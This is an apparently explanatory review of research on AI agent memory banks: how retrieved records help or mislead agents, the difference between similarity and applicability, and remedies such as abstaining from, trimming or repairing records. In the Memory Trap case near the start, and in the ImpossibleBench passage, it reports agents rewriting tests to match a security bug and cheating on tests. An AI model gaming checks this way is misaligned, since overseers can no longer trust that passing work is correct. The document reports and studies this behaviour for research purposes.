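# Teaching an AI agent when to ignore its own past experience

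## How AI agents store and reuse past experience

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools or acting in an environment such as a code repository. Many agents now have a memory. Software saves some of what happened on each task as individual records in a store called a memory bank. When a new task comes in, the software searches the bank for records that look similar and gives them to the model.

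Memory often helps agents, but it can also mislead them. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with and without five memory systems. On 133 tasks that the agent had mostly failed in earlier runs, it solved 35.3% without memory and 42.6% with the best system. But on 76 tasks that the agent solved every time without memory, they found 115 failed runs in which a remembered solution had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit. Researchers call it negative transfer when past experience leaves an agent worse off than having none.

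*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a saved note led an agent to hide a bug. Claude Opus 4.7 was given ten small repair jobs. In each one, a code file was correct and read-only while its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The model kept a note across the sessions, which by the end included the line "Fix the test to match solution's actual behavior." In a new session, it received the same request for a different file, but this time the test was right and the code was wrong. A permission check that should have denied everything to an unknown role gave it an administrator's rights. With the note loaded, the agent remarked on the security bug but still rewrote the test to expect that an unknown role may delete things, in both of two runs. Without the note, the same model left the test alone and reported the problem,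 again in both runs. Across five Claude models, agents with notes of this kind changed the test to match the bug in 33 of 60 runs, against none of 15 without memory.

Nobody had tampered with the note, which accurately described ten earlier jobs and would have been good advice for another job of the same sort. Liang and colleagues built the case to provoke the failure, so it doesn't show how often deployed agents fail this way. It does raise the questions of how an agent can recognise when to ignore a record it has found for the current task, and how developers can train and measure that ability.

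### From finished task to stored record and back

Chen and colleagues show how the five memory systems work by following one coding task through each of them. The agent has to add an option to a function called `where` in xarray, a Python data library, so that users can choose whether the result keeps metadata such as units. Its first edit causes older methods, which had always kept the metadata, to lose it when nobody sets the option. A test fails, the agent corrects the default, and the tests pass.

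A-Mem, Mem0 and Claude-Mem differ in what writes the record, but all three discard most of what happened. In A-Mem, the agent writes a note itself, and another model call adds keywords, tags and a one-sentence description. Mem0 collects the user's prompts, the agent's replies and some error output, and a separate model extracts short statements from them, for instance that `where` should preserve attributes when the option is unset. Claude-Mem passes every tool call to a background process that writes up whatever seems informative.

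Next, a small neural network converts the text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (384 of them in Claude-Mem's setup). Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Systems commonly compare two embeddings *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity, *u·v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

When a related task arrives, the agent or its software retrieves past records by forming a query, such as "How should where preserve attributes?", embedding it, and fetching the closest records. In Chen and colleagues' configuration, Supermemory returned at most five matches and applied a similarity threshold of 0.6. MemOS returned up to six, and if it found nothing, it searched again with its relevance cut-off set to zero. A system with that setting will nearly always return something, even if the bank holds nothing useful.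 The score measures how similar the texts are, not applicability, which is whether the old advice is valid for the new task.

The next step is injection, which adds the retrieved text to the input that the model reads before it acts. Supermemory's plugin does this automatically, while A-Mem shows the agent short previews and lets it choose which notes to open. After the task ends, the system may save the outcome to the bank as a new record, so earlier records can influence later ones.

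### What a record contains

The simplest record is a log, the full sequence of observations and actions from one task. A summary condenses a log into an account of what worked or failed and why. A rule leaves out that account and gives only an instruction, which may draw on many logs. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, describe the field's history in roughly this order, from keeping logs to refining them to abstracting across them. Other records hold facts, such as a user's preference or the location of a configuration file.

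Some systems store past experience in several forms at once. WikiTrace, which Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, extracts up to three short lessons from each past run and links each lesson to a summary of the run and the raw log, so the agent can go back and check.

Records fail in different ways depending on their form. A short rule can omit the conditions that made it true. In Liang and colleagues' broken-code tests, Claude Sonnet 5 covered up the defect in 82.3% of runs when it had its own notes, compared with 0.8% when it had raw transcripts of the same sessions and 3.2% when it had no memory. But in some of the same team's other experiments, on multi-step batch jobs, transcripts were as harmful as notes.

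Giving an agent whole logs of successful past runs can lower its success rate. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents such logs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Success fell from 72.4% to 20.1% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 78.4% to 59.7% on gpt-5.4-mini. The logs contained commands in an outdated format. Converting those commands to the current format raised the Qwen model's success to 82.1% with the logs otherwise at full length, so length was not the main cause of the drop.

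All these records are stored outside the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Luo and colleagues write the agent's choice of action as *a* ~ π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *I*, *o*, *m*), where θ stands for the weights, *I* for the standing instructions, *o* for the current observation and *m* for the retrieved records. Using the memory bank changes *m* and leaves θ fixed. A developer can therefore run the same task with *m* filled or empty, and an agent can leave out a record on one task and use it on the next. A lesson that training has spread through the weights can't be removed and restored as cleanly.

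### Declining to use a record

Memory abstention means choosing not to use a retrieved record while still doing the task. It is the right choice when the record's memory value is negative, meaning the agent can expect a worse result on the task with the record than without it.

*Learning When to Remember* (2026) borrows the idea of abstention from research on models that decline questions they are unsure about, but applies it one step earlier. The system decides whether to put a memory in the prompt, and the model answers either way. The paper argues for treating withholding a memory separately from declining to answer, because people can see and correct a wrong answer, while a wrong record in the prompt biases all the reasoning that follows.

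Deleting a record removes it for every future task, including those it would have helped with. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a team of agents that answers factual questions and has a stored rule to keep only the primary director when a film lists several. The rule lowered the score on one question, but the system left it unchanged, and it helped with later questions of the kind it suited. In *StateWise* (2026), removing a corrupted record reduced harm, but task completion stayed much closer to its level with the corrupted record than to its level with a correct one, because the agent now lacked information it needed. An agent that sets aside a record it needs will also lack that information, but only for that task.

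Most memory systems forget by deleting old or unused records, regardless of the current task. A system can also skip storing a doubtful record, a choice that *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) treats as a separate design question.

There are four points at which a system or agent can stop a record:

1. Before retrieval, by not searching. *CAVE-Mem* (2026), a system that treats abstention as a normal outcome, does this when an initial compatibility check fails, and falls back on the answer it would have given without past experience.
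2. Before injection, by searching and then withholding what comes back. A similarity threshold is the crudest version. *CAVE-Mem* also withholds a candidate if it belongs to a family of records that has measurably hurt results.
3. Before acting, when the model has read the record and has to judge it. Lee and colleagues prompt their agent to open the original log when a lesson is short on detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson. One wrong rule in their study, produced by an earlier memory system, had a lamp task ending as soon as the object sat beside the lit lamp. The log behind the rule contradicted it.
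4. After acting, by noticing the mistake and changing course. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, describe an agent that followed a remembered skill into the wrong component of Sphinx, a documentation tool. It reproduced the bug, ruled that component out, and fixed the right file two steps later.

Filtering out a past experience before its text reaches the prompt prevents it from influencing the model. If the decision is made later, the agent has more evidence to go on because it has seen more of the task.

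### How closely agents follow what they retrieve

A bad record matters because agents tend to follow their records closely. The standard study of this is *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested three agents, mostly on the small model GPT-4o-mini: EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about health records (2,392 tasks); AgentDriver, which plans a car's path over a few seconds (2,000 tasks); and an agent that classifies attacks on networked devices (1,200 tasks). For each task, the agents retrieved one to four past cases and used them as worked examples.

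For every task, the researchers measured how similar the input was to the inputs of the retrieved records, and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output. For health records, they compared questions by cosine similarity and programs with a code-plagiarism detector. For driving, they used distances between vectors. As the memory bank filled up and closer matches became available, the two similarities rose together. When a new task closely resembles an old one, the agent tends to produce a very similar output, which the researchers named the experience-following property. The pattern also appeared in AgentDriver on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

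The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Similar tasks usually have similar correct answers, so outputs would converge somewhat even if the agent ignored its records. The plots also show running averages, which can drift together as a memory bank grows. For driving, the paper's appendix describes output similarity as a comparison between the predicted path and the true one, which, taken literally, measures accuracy. Xiong and colleagues provide better evidence in experiments where they changed what the agent stored or saw.

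In the first of these, each agent began with a small bank and followed one of four storage policies. The table gives the percentage of tasks done correctly.

| What the agent added to its bank | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that passed a check against the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

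Storing every new experience worked worse than adding nothing to the fixed bank of records, even though it left the health-records agent with 2,411 records instead of 100. The difference was clear for two of the agents. Strict selection did best throughout, but it is the policy deployed agents can use least often, because it requires the correct answer or a person who knows it. The realistic substitute, a language model's approval, helped a great deal on health records but did worse than the fixed bank on driving.

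To isolate the cause, Xiong and colleagues ran a second experiment on the driving agent, keeping the retrieved cases the same but replacing the agent's stored paths with the true ones. This error-free version immediately outperformed the ordinary agent, so the content of the records was affecting what the agent did. The gap widened over the run when the agent stored everything, and also when a language model approved what was stored. They call this error propagation. The agent retrieves a flawed path, imitates it, and stores the imitation, which it then retrieves in a later task. With strict selection the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent slightly outperformed the error-free version.

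Deleting bad records helps only as far as the judge identifying them is reliable. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had led to poor results in past uses. When they scored those uses against true answers, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model did the scoring, the same policy lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. In the version of the paper published at the ACL conference, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) also report that some seemingly correct runs mislead the agent when it reuses them. They suggest using results on later tasks to judge a record's quality without extra labeling.

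The evidence is mixed on whether models stronger than GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, follow their records less blindly. Liang and colleagues also tested their notes on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The notes raised the cheating rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%, but raised that of the older Sonnet 4.6 by only 4 percentage points. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model they tried, rose from 18% to 19%.

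Memory appears to have much less effect in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues examined 8,000 coding runs on the model gpt-6-luna with three memory systems, and found that the agent acted on only 714 of the records it received. A second model judged that 421 of those helped and 16 did harm, with the effect of most of the rest unclear. Success rates stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those without memory. These results are compatible with experience-following, because most of the records were irrelevant to the task, while the agents in Xiong and colleagues' study saw worked examples of the job they were doing.

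The danger therefore grows as retrieval gets better at finding close matches. The permission check resembled the ten stale tests in almost every respect, with the same request, file names and read-only code, and a failing test. A stricter similarity threshold could easily have let that note through while blocking a less similar record that would have helped.

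## When a past experience applies to the present task

A past error can closely resemble the present one and still need a different fix. *Learning When to Remember*, which builds a controller that decides whether to inject a record, describes two such failures from work with a coding agent on a real Python repository. Both involved SQLite, a database that lives in a single file, and they produced almost identical logs. In one, an old connection had stayed open and kept the database locked, so the fix was to release the connection. In the other, a migration was stale, meaning that the database's tables lagged behind the code, and the fix was to run `alembic upgrade head`, which brings the tables up to date. In cases like these, the agent would recognise a familiar error, confidently apply the stored fix, and make things worse.

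The same paper lists other pairs. Activating the wrong virtual environment (the set of packages a Python project runs with) and setting the wrong search path for modules both caused a `ModuleNotFoundError` that pointed to the same file. An invalid configuration key and a missing backup directory both raised a `KeyError`. These are recollections without counts, so they don't establish how common look-alikes are, but they show that the log can lack the fact needed to choose between two fixes. The agent then has to find that fact, for instance by checking whether another process still has the database file open, or by comparing the database's migration version with the newest one in the repository.

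### Similarity, relevance, applicability and memory value

A record can resemble the present task without being relevant to it, be relevant without being applicable, and be applicable without having positive memory value. A record is relevant if it contains information that bears on the task, even if its advice is not valid there.

Similar wording doesn't make a past record relevant. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a sentence saying that a highway is open with one saying that a visitor center is open. The two share most of their words, but the second doesn't help an agent choose a route. A relevant record may also be worded differently from the task. *Jetriever* (2026) describes an agent that could recall a user's allergy when asked about it, but didn't take it into account when the user wanted a recipe.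 A request for a recipe needn't mention allergies, so a search for similar text can easily miss the record that matters most.

The locked-database record is relevant to the stale migration because it covers the same database and symptoms and includes a cause worth ruling out. It doesn't apply, though, because its fix is wrong for a stale migration.

Finally, an applicable record can be of no help, because the agent may have succeeded without it or may fail to use it. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the model gpt-oss-120b records that contained the answer to a question, and it still got 54% of those cases wrong.

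### Why a similarity score can't give the sign of memory value

Write *R* for the agent's result on a task *t*, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value of a record *m* is

Δ(*m*, *t*) = E[*R* | *t*, with *m*] − E[*R* | *t*, without *m*]

where E stands for the expected result, and the same agent attempts the same task in both terms. For tasks that the agent either passes or fails, this is the same as

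Δ(*m*, *t*) = P(fails without *m*, succeeds with it) − P(succeeds without *m*, fails with it).

The first probability is the chance that the record turns a failure into a success, and the second is the chance of the reverse. An agent that already succeeds 95% of the time can therefore gain at most 5 percentage points from a record, but could lose up to 95.

A similarity score depends only on the two texts being compared, but a record's value also depends on the agent and on facts that may not appear in either text. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent fixes either database failure half the time without help. The locked-database record raises that to 80% when the database is locked and lowers it to 30% when the migration is stale, so the record is worth +0.3 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. Because the logs match, the similarity score is practically the same in both cases, so any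 threshold would admit the record in both or block it in both.

Yang and colleagues found only a weak link between a record's similarity to a question and its value in answering it. Their records were pages that a web agent had visited. They had gpt-oss-120b answer later questions with and without one of these records, including the same unrelated filler text both times. Across 1,157 pairs of record and question, the correlation between cosine similarity and the record's measured value was only 0.09. Whether the record contained the answer mattered much more. Records helped in 36.0% of pairs where they contained the answer, compared with 6.8% when the same records were paired with other questions of the same kind.

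The correlation is weak partly because a single record rarely changed anything. The difference was exactly zero in 84.8% of pairs, which leaves little for any score to predict. The measurements also depended on where the record appeared in the prompt, and moving it changed whether it counted as helpful, harmful or neutral in about 10% of cases. The model answered in one step and took no actions, so the figure of 0.09 may not carry over to agents. The same team found no measurable effect of memory on two coding benchmarks.

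A record's value also depends on which other records the agent sees. In *UpliftMem*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026) therefore define value for a whole set of records *S*, as the expected utility with *S* minus the expected utility with no records. In their example, a shopper wants a waterproof backpack for under $60. Without memory, the agent buys one for $49. With the most similar records, it follows an old recommendation and buys one for $89. A less similar record suggests filtering by price, which deals with the budget directly. When they trained a retriever on measured differences of this kind, scoring whole sets led to more accurate decisions than scoring each record alone, by about nine percentage points on both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

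A record can't have one permanent score, because its value depends on the task. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) shows two problems with ranking records by how much they have helped so far instead of by similarity. First, the effect of keeping a record in the bank is the chance that the system retrieves it multiplied by the difference it makes once retrieved, so even a useful record has no effect if it is never retrieved. An estimate near zero can therefore mean that a record is useless or that it has never been tried. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversation histories, this ambiguity affected 54% of the records that the questions required. Behnam and Wang address it by reserving a few places in the prompt for records chosen at random. Second, even with that change, no way of averaging a record's value over past questions predicted its value on new ones.

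### Harm is greatest when the overlap is partial

Tang and colleagues tested what happens when a stored answer was correct for the old question but may not suit the new one. They ran Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna with four memory systems on three sets of questions, and sorted the cases by whether the stored answer still held. In one set, a fact changes. For example, Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, a French club, in the record and for Inter Miami in the new question. In another set, the question changes. In one case, the stored answer is that an argument about iron being liquid at room temperature is logically valid, and the new question is whether the argument's conclusion is true. The third set changes the numbers in questions from CLADDER, a benchmark on cause and effect. In one example, the old probabilities imply that eating citrus raises the chance of scurvy, while the new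 ones imply that it doesn't.

On the CLADDER questions, adding the memory system Mem0 raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 58.8% to 80.4% where the stored answer still held, and lowered it from 58.4% to 45.5% where it didn't. In the second group, memory turned 15.3% of the answers from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right, so a record that doesn't apply can occasionally help.

Similarity can't account for the contrast on the CLADDER questions. For each stored case, the researchers chose one new question where the old answer held and one where it didn't, matching the two as closely as they could on similarity of wording and overlap of evidence. On the CLADDER and iron-style questions, however, they counted memory as applicable whenever the old and new answers were the same, even if the numbers or the question had changed. A model that always copied the stored answer would score 100%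 on those cases and 0% on the rest. Some of the rise to 80.4% may therefore come from the same uncritical copying as the fall to 45.5%.

The researchers then examined how the harm from memory varied with the overlap between the request and the record. They measured overlap as the number of content words the two share, divided by the number that appear in either. The cases that memory spoiled clustered at intermediate overlap, while those that survived were more common at low and high overlap. To check that overlap itself caused this pattern, the researchers split each record into separate pieces of evidence and varied how many the new request repeated. With little overlap, memory made little difference. The harm grew as overlap increased, peaked at intermediate levels, and turned into a benefit as the request came to match the old case.

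At low overlap, the model has little reason to rely on the record. With more overlap, the record looks like a precedent, but one of the facts behind its answer may still differ. The recovery at the highest overlap is partly due to the experiment's design, because adding the last pieces of evidence also restored the ones that made the old answer right. High overlap doesn't guarantee that the old answer applies. The two iron questions share every premise and the conclusion, but the old answer is wrong for the new one.

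Similarity filters handle this pattern poorly because they discard the records with the least influence and keep many of the misleading ones. On the CLADDER questions, using GPT-5.6 Luna with the memory system MemGPT, a filter raised accuracy from 48.6% to 53.2% when the stored answer was no longer correct, but the model reached 58.4% without memory. When the stored answer was still correct, the filter lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 67.2%.

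### Removing only the parts that don't carry over

Tang and colleagues' own remedy, MemTrim, edits a record instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. When the system stores a record, a language model breaks it into pairs of an attribute and a value, such as "Highway 5 status: open". The model also notes which question the record answered and which pairs the answer depended on. When a new request retrieves the record, the model breaks up the request in the same way, and MemTrim compares the two:

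- If a pair appears in both with the same value, MemTrim removes it from the record. The request already contains it, and repetition makes the old case look more persuasive than it is.
- If the attribute appears in both with different values, MemTrim also removes the pair from the record, so that the request's value stands.
- If a pair appears only in the record, MemTrim keeps it as possible new information.

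MemTrim treats the old answer separately, dropping it if any pair it depended on conflicts with the request. If there is no such conflict, MemTrim keeps the answer when the question is the same and relabels it when the question is different. So it drops "France" from the Messi record because that answer depended on his club. It keeps the "yes" in the iron record but labels it as a judgement about validity.

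The table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy in percent, using Mem0 as the memory system.

| Questions | Does the stored answer hold? | No memory | Mem0 | Mem0 with MemTrim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | Yes | 65.4 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Changed facts | No | 68.9 | 62.2 | 75.3 |
| Validity or truth | Yes | 84.9 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Validity or truth | No | 84.7 | 79.4 | 88.5 |
| Cause and effect | Yes | 58.8 | 80.4 | 84.5 |
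| Cause and effect | No | 58.4 | 45.5 | 64.9 |

MemTrim performed best throughout, but a much simpler method achieved most of the improvement. Prompting the model to prioritize the current request over retrieved text brought accuracy on the cause-and-effect questions to 81.6% where the stored answer held and 58.8% where it didn't. The second figure matches the accuracy without memory, which is about the best a model can achieve by ignoring a bad record. MemTrim scored six points higher, so something else must also help, perhaps the facts it leaves in the record.

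MemTrim also depends on the request stating what has changed, as all three example questions do. An agent dealing with a stale migration has only a log, and nothing in that log contradicts the record about the locked database, so MemTrim would give the agent the wrong fix.

### Repairing a record instead of rejecting it

The household logs that hurt Qwen2.5-14B's performance are the clearest case of records worth repairing. Li and colleagues raised its success rate from 20.1% to 82.1% by rewriting just 19 of the logs' 877 lines into the current command format. A gate that rejected the logs would only have returned the agent to 72.4%, its success rate without them.

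Shortening the logs did not work as well as rewriting them. When the logs were cut to about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word) but still contained the old commands, the success rate was only 23.1%. On the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the unrepaired logs lowered the success rate from 87.3% to 69.4%. With the rewritten logs, it was 88.1%.

The full system, MATE, rewrites commands, strips out old instructions, pairs each action with what the agent observed before and after it, and trims the result to a fixed length. With about a tenth of the text, it reached 81.3% on the 14B model and 93.3% on the 72B model. Rewriting the commands accounted for most of the improvement. Without that step, the 14B model reached 51.5%, while a bare list of corrected commands was enough for 79.1%. There is very strong evidence that repairing the logs undoes the damage. Whether repair beats leaving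 the logs out is less certain for the 14B model, where MATE's advantage over no memory fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.065).

This kind of repair requires someone to know what changed. MATE applies only the rewrites a developer has supplied and leaves every other command unchanged. Condensing the logs can also remove useful information. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints, the 72B model produced an acceptable plan 0.3% of the time without retrieved logs, 6.4% with MATE's condensed records, and 11.3% with the full logs.

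Some past tasks differ from the present one in the steps they require, not just in wording. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) used two kinds of household instruction that look almost the same, "put X in Y" and "put a clean X in Y". The second needs an extra washing step, and changing the command format of an old log would not add it. They tested the model Qwen-Plus on "put a clean X in Y" tasks, with stored experience of either that kind alone or both kinds. When the memory held full logs, including the earlier "put X in Y" experience lowered success from 80.5% to 71.0%. When it held short general lessons distilled from the logs, including that experience raised success from 65.5% to 72.0%.

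A lesson such as "check countertops and tables first" applies more widely than a full log because it holds whether or not the object has to be clean, but it's less informative. Lessons and full logs worked about equally well when the experience was mixed, and full logs were much better when they all came from the right kind of task. Mixed logs did the most harm on tasks that the model couldn't solve without memory, where success was 26.1 points lower than with logs of the right kind. Success didn't fall on tasks it could already solve. An agent that doesn't know how to proceed is the most likely to need a log to follow, and one that is only nearly right will mislead it.

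A similar change could fix the locked-database record. The advice in the record is to release the connection. Adding that this worked when another process was holding the lock would give the agent a condition to check. When the agent faces a stale migration, it could then use the record to rule out a lock held by another process.

### The same record can help one agent and hurt another

How useful a memory is also depends on the agent and how far it has got in the task. *REM*, by Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), treats this as the central problem. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a record can be relevant to a task but unhelpful at a particular decision. For example, an agent that has already found the faulty line of code gains little from a record about where to look, and the record may lead it to abandon a good idea.

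REM turns each finished coding run into a document of about 270 tokens covering where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix. On a new task, the software finds the five closest documents, a language model picks one, and the agent reads it before starting. REM also stores a longer record of the actual edits and checks, up to 12,000 characters, but shows it only after the agent first fails a test or similar check, which REM treats as a sign that the agent is struggling. The software removes this record from the prompt after one turn so that the earlier solution doesn't influence every later step.

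The researchers tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 bug-fixing tasks, running each three times. The agent fixed 24.9% of the bugs without memory and 27.6% with REM, at 17% lower cost. The success rate was 25.3% when every agent saw the longer record at its first edit, and 24.9% when the record stayed in place after a failed check. It was 26.9% when agents never saw the record, so most of the gain came from the short document. The order of these results is consistent with the idea that timing matters, but none of the differences in success is statistically significant, and 99 tasks are too few to settle the question.

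They then ran the comparison on five Claude models. The table shows the percentage of bugs each model fixed in one run. The last column uses a document made from the past run that the benchmark labels as related.

| Model | No memory | Short document | Full REM | Document from the labelled run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
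| Opus 4.6 | 31.3 | 32.3 | 31.3 | 32.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 47.5 | 50.5 |

The short document helped the three weaker models and hurt the two strongest. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues suggest that it replaces the reasoning of an agent that would have found the fault on its own.

The same reversal could occur even if strong models were no easier to distract, because a better agent has more successes for a record to spoil and fewer failures for it to fix. Let *b* be the agent's success rate without memory, *r* the share of its failures that a record fixes, and *h* the share of its successes that the record spoils. The record then changes the success rate by *r*(1 − *b*) − *hb*, which is negative once *b* exceeds *r*/(*r* + *h*). If *r* is 10% and *h* is 15%, for example, memory raises the success rate by 5 percentage points for an agent that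 succeeds 20% of the time and lowers it by 2.5 points for one that succeeds half the time.

One run per model is weak evidence for the size of these effects. Repeating the no-memory test on Sonnet 4.5 gave 23, 26 and 25 fixed bugs, so a difference of two or three can arise by chance. Opus 4.8 fixed eight fewer bugs with the short document, which is unlikely to be chance, but Sonnet 5 fixed only two fewer, which could be.

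Other studies also find that stronger agents gain less from past experience, but not that it makes them worse. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents sequences of machine-learning problems and compared their results when they kept everything from earlier problems with their results when they started afresh each time. On a 100-point scale, keeping experience improved the final solutions of Sonnet 4.6, which started out weakest, by 7.6 points. The two strongest, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 0.9 and 0.8 points lower with it, which is close to no effect. All five agents reached good solutions sooner on average when they kept their experience, which may be the main benefit of memory for a strong agent that has time to work the problem out. In *LifeMem* (2026), stored experience raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 28.8 to 44.1 and that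 of the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp from 41.1 to 48.0.

### Whether better retrieval would solve the problem

In the REM experiments, giving the agent a relevant past run helped little and sometimes hurt, which suggests that poor search results aren't the only problem. The benchmark labels one related past run for each task. Sonnet 4.5 fixed 23 of the 99 bugs without memory, 23 with a summary of the labelled run, 24 with the full log, and 23 with a summary of an unrelated run. It did slightly better, fixing 26, with a short document made from the labelled run. Even with that document, Opus 4.8 fixed five fewer bugs than it did without memory. The benchmark's creators had earlier reported that the right summary raised success from 26.3% to 34.3%, but REM's agent showed no such gain.

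On these tasks, then, a perfect search for the related run would have changed very little. In practice, REM's best version put the labelled run first for 68.7% of tasks, compared with 55.6% for the best of four existing memory systems. Each labelled run is relevant to its task and comes from the same code repository, but the REM researchers did not measure how closely the old fix resembled the one the new bug needed. Their result is evidence against the idea that finding a related record is enough, but they didn't test a search that returned only applicable records.

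An agent can also fail mainly because it doesn't retrieve the right record. *Jetriever* reports results on InMind, a set of 125 requests where the decisive record doesn't resemble the request, as with the allergy and the recipe. GPT-5-mini handled 84.0% of them correctly when given the record. When it relied on a memory system to find the record, the best of six systems reached 14.4%, and a plain similarity search reached at most 16.0%.

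The two results differ because of what the records contain. An agent can't learn about a user's allergy by working on a recipe, so it needs the record and gains a great deal when a search finds it. A coding agent can usually track down a bug by reading the code and running tests, so a record has less to add and more to disrupt. Better text matching would still have returned the locked-database fix for the stale migration, because the two logs were alike.

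## Why a model that sees irrelevant text often cannot ignore it

A search for similar text can't determine which records apply, so a developer might instead put every plausible record in the prompt and let the model disregard what doesn't help. The model then has both the task and the records to work from, which give it far more information than a similarity score. It can also use one helpful line from a record that is otherwise wrong, and no filter discards a good record by mistake.

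The proposal assumes that a model can recognise useless text and will then answer as if the text weren't there. Its supporters can also argue that any remaining failures should fade as models get stronger and reason for longer. Researchers have tested these assumptions with distractors, meaning text that doesn't help with a task and may mislead. Most of the tests use exam-style questions rather than agents with memory banks, so they are only indirect evidence about the proposal.

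### One irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early test, GSM-IC. It contains many variations of 100 school arithmetic problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. In one problem, Maria's $8 bar of soap lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence mentioned that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one prompting method, the model's output then had Maria buying soap every 10 months and gave an answer of $960.

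With step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on versions with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved every variation of only 6 of the 100 problems, though this is a harsh measure because each problem had about 40 variations. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on another topic.

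Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the extra sentence made wrong answers more likely but hardly ever prevented the model from producing the correct one.

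An agent usually retrieves several records at once. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC to measure what happens as distractors accumulate. A program generates each problem from a graph of quantities, some needed for the answer and the rest distractors, and then checks every step of a model's solution. On problems that needed five steps, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%.

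Final answers were right more often than these figures suggest, because the figures count a whole solution as wrong if any step is wrong. Yang and colleagues also report that distractors reduce accuracy more on problems with more steps. The size of that effect is unclear, because the growth rate they give for Grok-3-Beta's errors on five-step problems doesn't match the accuracies they quote.

### Filtering passages or training on bad ones

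*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as robust to retrieval if relevant text improves its performance and irrelevant text doesn't harm it. Both conditions are necessary because a model could meet the second by never using what it retrieves.

Llama-2-13B failed to ignore irrelevant text. On five sets of questions, giving it Google's top result raised its scores on three sets and lowered them on the two that required unstated commonsense steps. One such question was whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a rhinoceros. Random passages lowered its scores by more than 10 percentage points on average.

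Their first remedy leaves the model unchanged and checks its answers. The model answers twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without. A much smaller model then estimates the probability that the passage entails the first answer, meaning that the answer follows from the passage. If the probability is at least 50%, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise, it uses the answer given without the passage.

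The filter prevented the harm but also removed much of the benefit. The researchers examined cases where a passage had helped the model answer correctly but the filter gave the answer a low support score. In about half of them, the small model used as the filter was wrong about entailment. In at least a third of the rest, the answer didn't follow from the passage alone, perhaps because the answering model had combined the passage with information from its training. An entailment test would be a poor fit for many agent records for the same reason. For example, a note about which file held an earlier bug can save an agent an hour without entailing anything about the current fix.

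The second remedy was to train the model on a mixture of good and bad passages. For single-step questions, the training set had 1,000 examples, split equally among those with the top search result, a low-ranked result and a random passage. When given random passages, the trained model did about as well as a version trained and tested without retrieval. Compared with a model trained only on top results, it was 3.2 points more accurate with random passages and no worse with good ones.

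Size alone didn't have the same effect as training. On the single-step questions, Llama-2-70B beat the trained 13B model by 4.3 points without retrieval, but when both were given Google's top result, the trained 13B model led by at least 3.3 points. The training and test questions came from the same datasets, so the experiment doesn't show that the skill carries over to other kinds of task.

### How irrelevant text gets into the answer

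Copying explains only some of these errors. Yoran and colleagues looked at single-step questions that Llama-2-13B answered correctly on its own but incorrectly when given a passage. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked result, but only 37% of the time when it was random.

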